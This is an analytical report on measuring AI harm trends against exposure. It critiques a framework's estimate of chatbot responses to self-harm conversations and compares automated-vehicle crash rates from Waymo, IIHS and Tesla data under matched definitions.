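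Trout and colleagues call their conclusion "directional but not definitive". They point out that they have only three annual figures, that companies have reasons to hide failures in their own operations, and that the incident index is a very noisy measure of how often AI goes wrong. The usage index also has faults. For example, token counts rise when models reason longer, even if people ask no more questions.

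They also warn that the ratio leaves out the size of losses, and they think the worst losses are growing. Their examples range from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. Even if incidents per use really fell to 19.6% of their 2023 level, a 5.1-fold rise in average severity would cancel the improvement.

### Asking a narrower question

An index that adds lawsuits to account bans has no clear definition of harm. The framework from Mengesha and colleagues requires the analyst to define the harm first, in a "monitoring question" that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods.

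The quality of the evidence determines how much confidence to place in an estimate. The best evidence is a direct count from an authoritative source. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources, and if those are too weak, asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom, the analyst gives no estimate.

Comparing the two periods gives one of four categories:

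| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escalating | Rising | Rising |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising |
| Receding | Falling | Falling |

If either trend is unknown or nearly flat, the question is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues classified three of their five cases this way, including one on deepfake investment scams in the United States. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. But nobody knows how many people saw a deepfake scam and ignored it. The researchers thought exposure had probably grown faster than harm, but didn't consider the evidence good enough to classify the case.

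They also abstained on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms. Verizon's annual reports on data breaches recorded 117 breaches at such firms in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose by about 40%. The mix of organisations that give Verizon data changes every year, which may explain why the two figures moved in opposite directions. Nearly all the recorded incidents at large firms were successful breaches, probably because firms deal with failed attacks internally, so there is no count of all attacks to use as a denominator.

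Abstaining is one of the framework's strengths. A table of raw counts would have shown a trend in both cases.

### The chatbot and self-harm case

The main example covers conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is a response that encourages either or fails to discourage it.

No public source counts such conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated them. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, took the roughly 18% who are in the United States, and used shares of web traffic to scale the result up to include other chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They applied OpenAI's estimate, from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations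 with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The weekly totals added up to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

To estimate harm, they multiplied these conversations by the share of undesired responses, also based on OpenAI's figures. The share was 60% through July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The table below roughly reconstructs the calculation for 2025, assuming that the number of users grew by the same amount each month.

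| Period | Conversations | Undesired share | Undesired responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of 2024 | 4 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January to July 2025 | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August and September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October to December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| All of 2025 | 12 million | 33% | 4 million |

Harm rose by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of three, so harm per conversation fell by about 44%. Mengesha and colleagues classified the trend as "Mitigating".

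This looks like a comparison of two measurements, but exposure is in both of them:

harm ÷ exposure = (exposure × undesired share) ÷ exposure = undesired share

The number of conversations cancels out, just as the number of defaults does when a bank multiplies its default rate by its loss given default. This leaves the fall from 60% to 33%, which restates OpenAI's test results. If the researchers had overestimated conversations tenfold in both years, they would have found the same fall. Exposure affects this fall only through the timing of conversations. If conversations had been spread evenly over 2025, the average share would have been 40% instead of 33%, because fewer of them would have come after the improvements.

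The estimate of exposure is also less independent than it seems, because the researchers applied the 0.15% figure from October 2025 to both years and to every chatbot. Their threefold rise therefore reflects only growth in users. If 0.10% of users had such conversations in 2024, exposure that year would have been 2.7 million, and the rise would have been about 4.5-fold.

### What the 58.6% means

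Mengesha and colleagues gave "Mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "Unclassifiable" 31.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%. To get these weights, they assumed that the exposure estimate for each year could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the harm estimate by a factor of two. They then drew many random sets of values from these ranges and classified each set.

Harm per exposure falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%. As a cautious adjustment, the method subtracts the second figure from the first, which gives the four named categories a total weight of about 68%. It divides this weight between "Mitigating" and "Escalating" in proportion to their draws and assigns the rest to "Unclassifiable". The 58.6% is therefore lower than the share of draws in which harm per exposure fell.

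The ranges are rough judgements, and the weights depend heavily on them. The weight on "Mitigating" would be about 79% if harm could be off by a factor of only 1.5, and about 39% if it could be off by a factor of three.

The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would affect both and cancel out, but the simulation adds it to the uncertainty in the trend. On the other hand, the simulation doesn't separately allow for the possibility that OpenAI's tests don't represent ordinary conversations.

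### How OpenAI chose its test conversations

OpenAI selected conversations that were especially likely to produce bad responses. This is a sensible way to find faults and compare versions of a model, because a test that every version passes exposes no faults or differences. But OpenAI warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", meaning ordinary use.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for the same two versions of GPT-5 on other difficult tests, which OpenAI had built around cases that its existing models handled poorly. Together, the two documents give several answers to the question of how much the October version improved on the August one:

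| Test | Failures, August version | Failures, October version | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 1,000 difficult self-harm conversations | 23% | 9% | 61% |
| Self-harm intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Self-harm instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |
| Ordinary use | Not given | Not given | About 65% |

The last row is the most relevant to the monitoring question, but OpenAI published only the reduction. If 2% of ordinary responses were undesired before the update and 0.7% after it, a reduction of 65%, applying the 2% to all of 2024 would give 80,000 undesired responses instead of 2.4 million. The 2.4 million and 4 million figures therefore shouldn't be quoted as estimates of how often chatbots mishandled these conversations.

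The trend is better supported, since every test shows an improvement, but its size is doubtful. The largest step in the calculation is an 87% reduction, from 60% under GPT-4o, an older model, to 8% under the October version of GPT-5. Clinicians who compared the same two models for OpenAI in difficult self-harm conversations found only 52% fewer undesired answers from GPT-5. Across the three mental health topics OpenAI studied, pairs of clinicians reached the same verdict only 71% to 77% of the time.

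OpenAI's definition of failure is also broader than the one in the monitoring question. It includes any response that doesn't fully comply with the behaviour OpenAI wants, which could include one that discourages self-harm but falls short in some other way. The rate of merely imperfect answers may not change in step with the rate of dangerous ones.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI published some results only as charts or relative changes, that they had no data on models before GPT-4o, and that they used ChatGPT to represent every chatbot. The last assumption became more important as ChatGPT's share of use fell from around 80% to around 60%. If ChatGPT had 60% of the conversations from August 2025 and the other chatbots didn't improve, the average undesired share for 2025 would be 44% instead of 33%.

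A better estimate would need the share of undesired responses in a random sample of ordinary conversations, graded the same way each year. OpenAI evidently has some such data, because it estimated the 65% reduction. But when OpenAI described a later update on sensitive conversations, it again cited internal tests designed around challenging cases.

### The same question in the incident databases

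Mengesha and colleagues searched the incident databases for this case to set a minimum for the amount of harm. They used a language model to estimate how many harmful events each entry in the AI Incident Database described. This gave two events in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

Almost all of the increase came from two composite entries, which describe a general problem instead of one event. One was about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers, and the other about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The number of such users measures exposure, because it includes everyone who might receive a harmful response, even those who received a good one. Adding these users to the harm total counts all of them as harmed, when they belong in the denominator of a harm rate.

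The AI Incident Database had six individual cases in 2025, compared with two in 2024. In the OECD's monitor, the individual cases involved one harmful event in 2024 and four in 2025. Dividing each count by the same threefold rise in exposure gives four different answers:

| Measure of harm | 2024 | 2025 | Change in harm per exposure | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate from OpenAI's tests | 2.4 million | 4 million | Down 44% | Mitigating |
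| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 | None | Unclassifiable |
| OECD monitor, individual cases | 1 | 4 | Up 33% | Escalating |
| AI Incident Database, all matches | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | Up at least 1,600-fold | Escalating |

The individual cases are far too few to establish a trend, and most concern people who were physically harmed, whereas the monitoring question is about what the chatbot wrote. The framework's procedure for searching databases abstains if either period has fewer than three full matches, and the AI Incident Database had only two for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless cite the database figures as agreeing in direction with their main estimate. The figures do agree on total harm, which rose on every measure, but not on harm per exposure.

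The database figures had almost no effect on the 58.6%. They only kept the simulation from drawing a harm total below the recorded minimum, and even 110,025 is less than 3% of the estimated 4 million.

### When a bias cancels out

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a trend can be more reliable than the figures behind it, because stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods. The condition is easiest to see in a formula:

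recorded growth = growth in harm × (reporting probability in the second period ÷ reporting probability in the first)

If the reporting probability is the same in both periods, the last term is 1, and recorded growth matches actual growth even if the database misses 99% of cases. Suppose harmful events rise from 1,000 to 1,500 while exposure doubles, so harm per exposure falls by 25%. The table shows what an analyst would find if 10% of events were recorded in the first year.

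| Reporting probability in the second year | Recorded events | Apparent change in harm per exposure | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 100, then 75 | Down 63% | Mitigating |
| 10% | 100, then 150 | Down 25% | Mitigating |
| 13.3% | 100, then 200 | None | Unclassifiable |
| 20% | 100, then 300 | Up 50% | Escalating |

If the reporting probability rose from 10% to just over 13%, that would be enough to hide the improvement, and a slightly larger rise would make it look like a worsening. A few well-publicised lawsuits could easily cause such a rise by prompting other families to come forward and journalists to look for similar cases. The insurers' index is less vulnerable to a rise in reporting. Even if the reporting probability had doubled, so that half of the recorded growth was spurious, incidents per use would still have fallen. The risk for the index is that the reporting probability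 fell and produced the decline.

A bias can also fail to cancel when reporting probabilities stay constant but the mix of events changes. Suppose a database records 50% of severe events and 1% of mild ones every year. In the first year there are 100 severe events and 10,000 mild ones, so it records 50 and 100, or 150 in total. In the second year, severe events halve and mild ones double, so it records 25 and 200, or 225 in total. Recorded events grow by 50%, while actual events almost double. If exposure grew by 75%, harm per exposure calculated from the database would fall by 14%, although the actual rate rose by 13%.

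A narrow monitoring question reduces this problem because events of one kind are more likely to have the same probability of being reported. The insurers' index is more exposed to it because each of its series covers many kinds of harm, and the mix probably changed between 2023 and 2025 as people began to use AI for different things.

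## Automated vehicles: crash rates with a known denominator and matched definitions

A crash is easier to recognise than a bad answer from a chatbot, and use is easier to define for vehicles, in miles, than for AI in general. Self-driving cars log their miles, and US companies have to report crashes to the federal government. Santoro, who found three competing denominators in one hospital, says that the denominator problem "largely does not exist" for vehicles, because regulators can compare crashes per mile across companies.

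The US government collects data on automated vehicle crashes but not on the miles driven, so crash rates can't be calculated from its data alone. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes its mileage voluntarily, and most of what outsiders know about the crash rates of driverless cars therefore comes from that one company.

### Which crashes companies report

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first ordered companies to report these crashes in 2021. The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It defines a crash as any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death. A car can count as involved without touching anything, for example if its sudden braking makes two other cars collide.

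The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays alert. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand.

For automated driving, the 2025 amendment removed one group of minor crashes and relaxed some deadlines:

| Crash | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
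| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| An airbag deploys or a vehicle needs towing | Within five days | Within five days |
| Damage above $1,000 | Monthly | Monthly |
| Damage up to $1,000, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | Monthly | Monthly |
| Damage up to $1,000, and another vehicle hit the automated car | Monthly | No report |

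Companies that fail to report can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The thresholds haven't changed since. In 2025, NHTSA announced plans for a rule that would make the order permanent, according to Mondaq. In May 2026, after reading 14 public comments, the agency decided to keep the order as it is for now, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The order names 106 companies, and NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports of automated-driving crashes a year.

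### A new threshold in the middle of a trend

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 crashes a year, both before and after the amendment, and drives the same number of miles.

| Type of crash | Actual crashes | Reported under the old rule | Reported under the new rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injury, airbag or towing | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Other damage above $1,000 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Minor damage, automated car hit something | 150 | 150 | 150 |
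| Minor damage, another vehicle hit the automated car | 350 | 350 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 650 |

Reported crashes per mile fall by 35%, although the cars drive as before. The most serious group of crashes rises from 20% to 31% of reports, so crashes seem less frequent but more serious. The cars also seem to be at fault more often. If the automated car hit something in 150 of the 500 more serious crashes, the share of reports in which it did so rises from 30% to 46%.

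An analyst could apply the new rule to the old reports, much as banks re-label old defaults, but would have to guess the repair cost of many small dents. Waymo (2025) instead announced, in release notes for its safety data, that it would stop comparing its property-damage crashes with those of human drivers, because no human data have the same lopsided threshold. It kept the comparisons for crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which companies had to report under both versions of the order.

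### Better telemetry and missing miles

Most automated driving systems have cameras, other sensors and a data link, so the company learns about a crash almost immediately. Level 2 cars usually belong to private owners, and their manufacturers may hear about a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable Level 2 crashes. One receives data from its cars and learns of 95, while the other relies on complaints and learns of 20. The first looks almost five times as dangerous. Dividing by miles driven wouldn't correct this, because the error is in the crash count. If the second company fitted better data links to its cars, its reported crash rate could rise nearly fivefold even if its cars crashed no more often.

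Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. The agency designed the order to find defects, and one well-described crash can be enough to start an investigation. NHTSA warns that it hasn't adjusted the crash counts for exposure.

Abraham and colleagues divided the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database by 23.4 million autonomous miles driven in California. The result, 1.67 incidents per million miles, is close to the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles that they give for human drivers. But their numerator, as they point out, includes near misses, software faults and incidents outside California, so the two figures could be close by coincidence.

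*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes without using a denominator. Of the 2,450 incidents Jang assembled from the federal files, 828 happened between 2021 and 2024, the years with matching data on human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was also smaller, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. This method can include every company, but it can't show which drivers are safer. A fleet could have a small share of single-vehicle crashes because it has few of them or because it has many crashes of other kinds.

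### The same fleet under two definitions

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, used Waymo's mileage to calculate a crash rate. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. People drove 222 billion miles in the same places over that period.

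For those years, Jang's files contain 455 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. Dividing these by 50 million miles gives 9.1 crashes per million miles. This is more than twice the human rate of 4.0 implied by the IIHS results, but the two rates are not directly comparable. Waymo's rate includes minor scrapes that few drivers would report to anyone, while the human rate includes only crashes reported to the police.

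The IIHS researchers therefore judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. An airbag deployment met this standard, but a complaint of pain from somebody who then left the scene did not. Of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from all companies, 22% met the standard, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars.

| Comparison | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Result |
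| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every Waymo contact against police-reported human crashes | 9.1 | 4.0 | Waymo 2.3 times as high |
| Police-reportable Waymo crashes against police-reported human crashes | 1.3 | 4.0 | Waymo 68% lower |
| The same, if half of human crashes go unreported | 1.3 | 8.0 | Waymo 84% lower |

Changing the definition in the second row reverses the conclusion. The comparison in that row is still slightly unfair to Waymo, because its figure includes every crash that a person should have reported, while the human figure includes only those that people did report. IIHS says around half of human crashes go unreported. Many of these were probably too minor to require a report, though, so the last row likely overstates Waymo's advantage.

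Waymo's crash count depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes were police-reportable. They counted 64 in 50 million miles, compared with 200 expected at the human rate, so they would have to have missed 136 for Waymo's advantage to disappear. Jang used a language model to apply a similar test and classified 26.8% of crashes as reportable, in a set where IIHS had found 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, to 79, its rate would still be 60% below the human one.

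A bigger concern is that the companies write the crash descriptions. Where a separate field named a police agency, Jang's model still classified 46% of the crashes as unreportable because the descriptions didn't mention the police. In another check, the location of the damage showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes. From the companies' accounts, the model identified only seven of them.

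### Waymo's comparison over 271 million miles

Waymo's own comparison is larger and more recent. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates below are per million miles. The crash counts and 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the published figures, using Waymo's method for the intervals.

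| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate (interval) | Human rate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag in the Waymo vehicle | 13 | 0.05 (0.03–0.08) | 1.06 | 95% lower |

None of the intervals comes near the human rate, so luck can't explain the differences. But the intervals don't allow for errors in the human rates, which depend on several adjustments.

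The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. Waymo's reported reduction was 92% after 170 million miles, according to Hawkins, and 94% after 220 million, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At a constant human rate of 0.21 per million miles, three crashes would produce all of these percentages, including the latest 95%. The improvement could therefore come entirely from Waymo's cars driving more miles without another serious-injury crash.

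Some recent serious injuries may also be missing from the count. Waymo counts a serious injury only after obtaining the police report, and marks the crash as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication. These crashes are unresolved, like a bank's open defaults. If two of them turned out to be serious, the total would rise to five and the reduction would fall to 91%.

### Matching the outcomes

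Airbag deployment is the outcome that can be matched most closely between automated and human-driven vehicles. A sensor triggers the airbag, so deployment doesn't depend on whether a driver or company reports the crash. Waymo counts federally reported crashes in which an airbag deployed and compares them with police-reported crashes of human-driven vehicles in which one did. It doesn't adjust for human-driven airbag crashes that are never reported to the police, because nobody has a good estimate of how many there are.

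Towing is a poor measure of crash severity, although it seems equally objective. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Operators often tow an automated car with little damage because it can't restart on its own. Counting every tow as a serious crash would make automated cars look worse for reasons unrelated to safety.

For injuries, Waymo counts every crash in which anybody was allegedly hurt, inside or outside its car. The human figure starts with injury crashes in police records. A NHTSA study by Blincoe and colleagues, based on police and insurance data and a national phone survey, estimated that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. The correction is:

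estimated injury crashes = police-reported injury crashes ÷ (1 − 0.32)

This multiplies the police count by 1.47. It is the same calculation as dividing a bank's reported losses by the probability that a loss is reported, except that somebody has measured the probability for crashes. The measurement is national, and Waymo concedes that its cities may differ.

For crashes with only property damage, the correction is larger and less certain. Waymo's site gives the unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, and attributes both figures to the same study. The first would multiply the count of police-reported crashes by 2.5 and the second by 3.3.

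Waymo also tries to compare its cars with people driving on similar roads. Its human data include only passenger vehicles in the areas it serves and leave out motorways. Within each city, it divides the map into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each cell by how much its own cars drive there. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is three crashes per million miles, but a taxi fleet that does half its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of four.

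In data up to July 2024, this adjustment raised the human rate by 18% for airbag crashes and 29% for injury crashes, according to Waymo. Applying the 29% to the latest figures gives a rough idea of how much the injury result depends on the two corrections:

| Human injury-crash rate | Per million miles | Waymo's rate is lower by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without the adjustment for place | 2.92 | 77% |
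| Without the adjustment for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| Without either | 1.99 | 66% |

Both corrections favour Waymo, and both are reasonable, but the company would have a large advantage without them.

Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. When two cars collide, police record one crash involving two vehicles. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Over 3.2 trillion miles, that is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts every crash that involves one of its vehicles, so its rate should be compared with the crashed-vehicle rate. Comparing it with the crash rate would make an average fleet look 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

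### Objections to the comparison

Waymo has an interest in the result, but it has published its method in peer-reviewed papers, and anyone can download its mileage and the identification number of each crash. The IIHS study found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. But IIHS had to use Waymo's mileage and the same federal reports, and the study's lead author, Eric Teoh, had also written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. The study is a useful check on the analysis, but it would not reveal an error in the mileage.

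The two studies also disagree about San Francisco. IIHS found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, its largest in any city, compared with 71% in Phoenix. Waymo notes that police in California under-record crashes with only property damage. This may explain part of the disagreement, because it would make San Francisco's human drivers look safer in the IIHS comparison. It can't be the whole explanation, because IIHS found a 71% reduction in Los Angeles, where the same problem should arise.

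Swiss Re, an insurer working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's property-damage claims were 88% lower than those for human drivers in general, and its bodily-injury claims were 92% lower, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

Another objection is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A careful driver might want a comparison with other careful drivers. Waymo replies that it measures its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The insurance study partly addresses a related objection, that human drivers often have older cars. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to cars from 2018 to 2021.

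Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough. If human drivers on the same roads had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would average 2.7 fatal crashes in 271 million miles, but would have none about 7% of the time by chance.

Easier driving conditions could also favor Waymo. Its cities get little snow, which is also true for the human drivers in the comparison. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the hours when its taxis are busiest because the human mileage data are annual averages.

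Empty cars can also distort injury comparisons, because a crash involving one has fewer people to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty automated car. Among the more severe crashes, somebody was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised their share to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that its airbag results, which don't depend on passengers, show the same size reduction as its injury results.

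A crash rate also leaves out harm that happens without a crash, such as when a self-driving car blocks an ambulance. The car's miles are still included in the rate's denominator, even though the incident isn't counted as a crash. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA told companies to address a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

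### Tesla's missing miles

Tesla started offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 and had reported 14 crashes there by January 2026. *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site Electrek of one crash per 57,000 miles, based on roughly 800,000 paid miles. If the mileage leaves out trips without paying passengers, the true crash rate is lower.

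Journalists compared this rate with two figures for human drivers, both given in EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026). The robotaxi rate is four times Tesla's own figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles, and nearly nine times a figure of one crash per 500,000 miles attributed to NHTSA.

Neither comparison uses matching definitions. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* reports that one of Tesla's cars hit a pole or tree at 1 mph, and that another was stationary when it and a bus collided. The 500,000-mile figure is equivalent to two crashes per million miles, close to the national rate of 1.9 that counts each collision once.

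If 22% of Tesla's crashes were police-reportable, as in the IIHS study, Tesla would have had about three such crashes, or 3.8 per million miles, compared with a national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. With only three crashes, Tesla's underlying rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 11 per million miles, so the matched comparison can't show whether its robotaxis are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

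Tesla can be compared with Waymo without using human crash data. Tesla had 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, or 17.5 per million miles, while Waymo had 9.1 per million miles up to 2024, counting all reported contacts. This is a worrying sign, particularly because Tesla reported under the narrower 2025 threshold, which covers fewer crashes. But the cities and years differ, and Tesla's mileage is an estimate.

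For months, outsiders couldn't check what had happened in Tesla's robotaxi crashes. The federal order lets companies ask to keep their descriptions confidential, and Tesla did so, according to Fortune (2026). Tesla later removed the redactions, and Electrek then counted 17 incidents up to March 2026, all with a safety monitor in the car. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote human operator was driving in at least two of them. Those crashes arguably don't belong in a rate for automated driving.

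The correction for Waymo required logged miles, outcomes defined the same way for automated and human drivers, and an outside estimate of how many human crashes go unreported. The last two would work just as well for Tesla, since its crashes can also set off airbags and the human drivers used for comparison are the same. Outsiders lack Tesla's mileage by month and city, with separate totals for supervised, remote and driverless operation.
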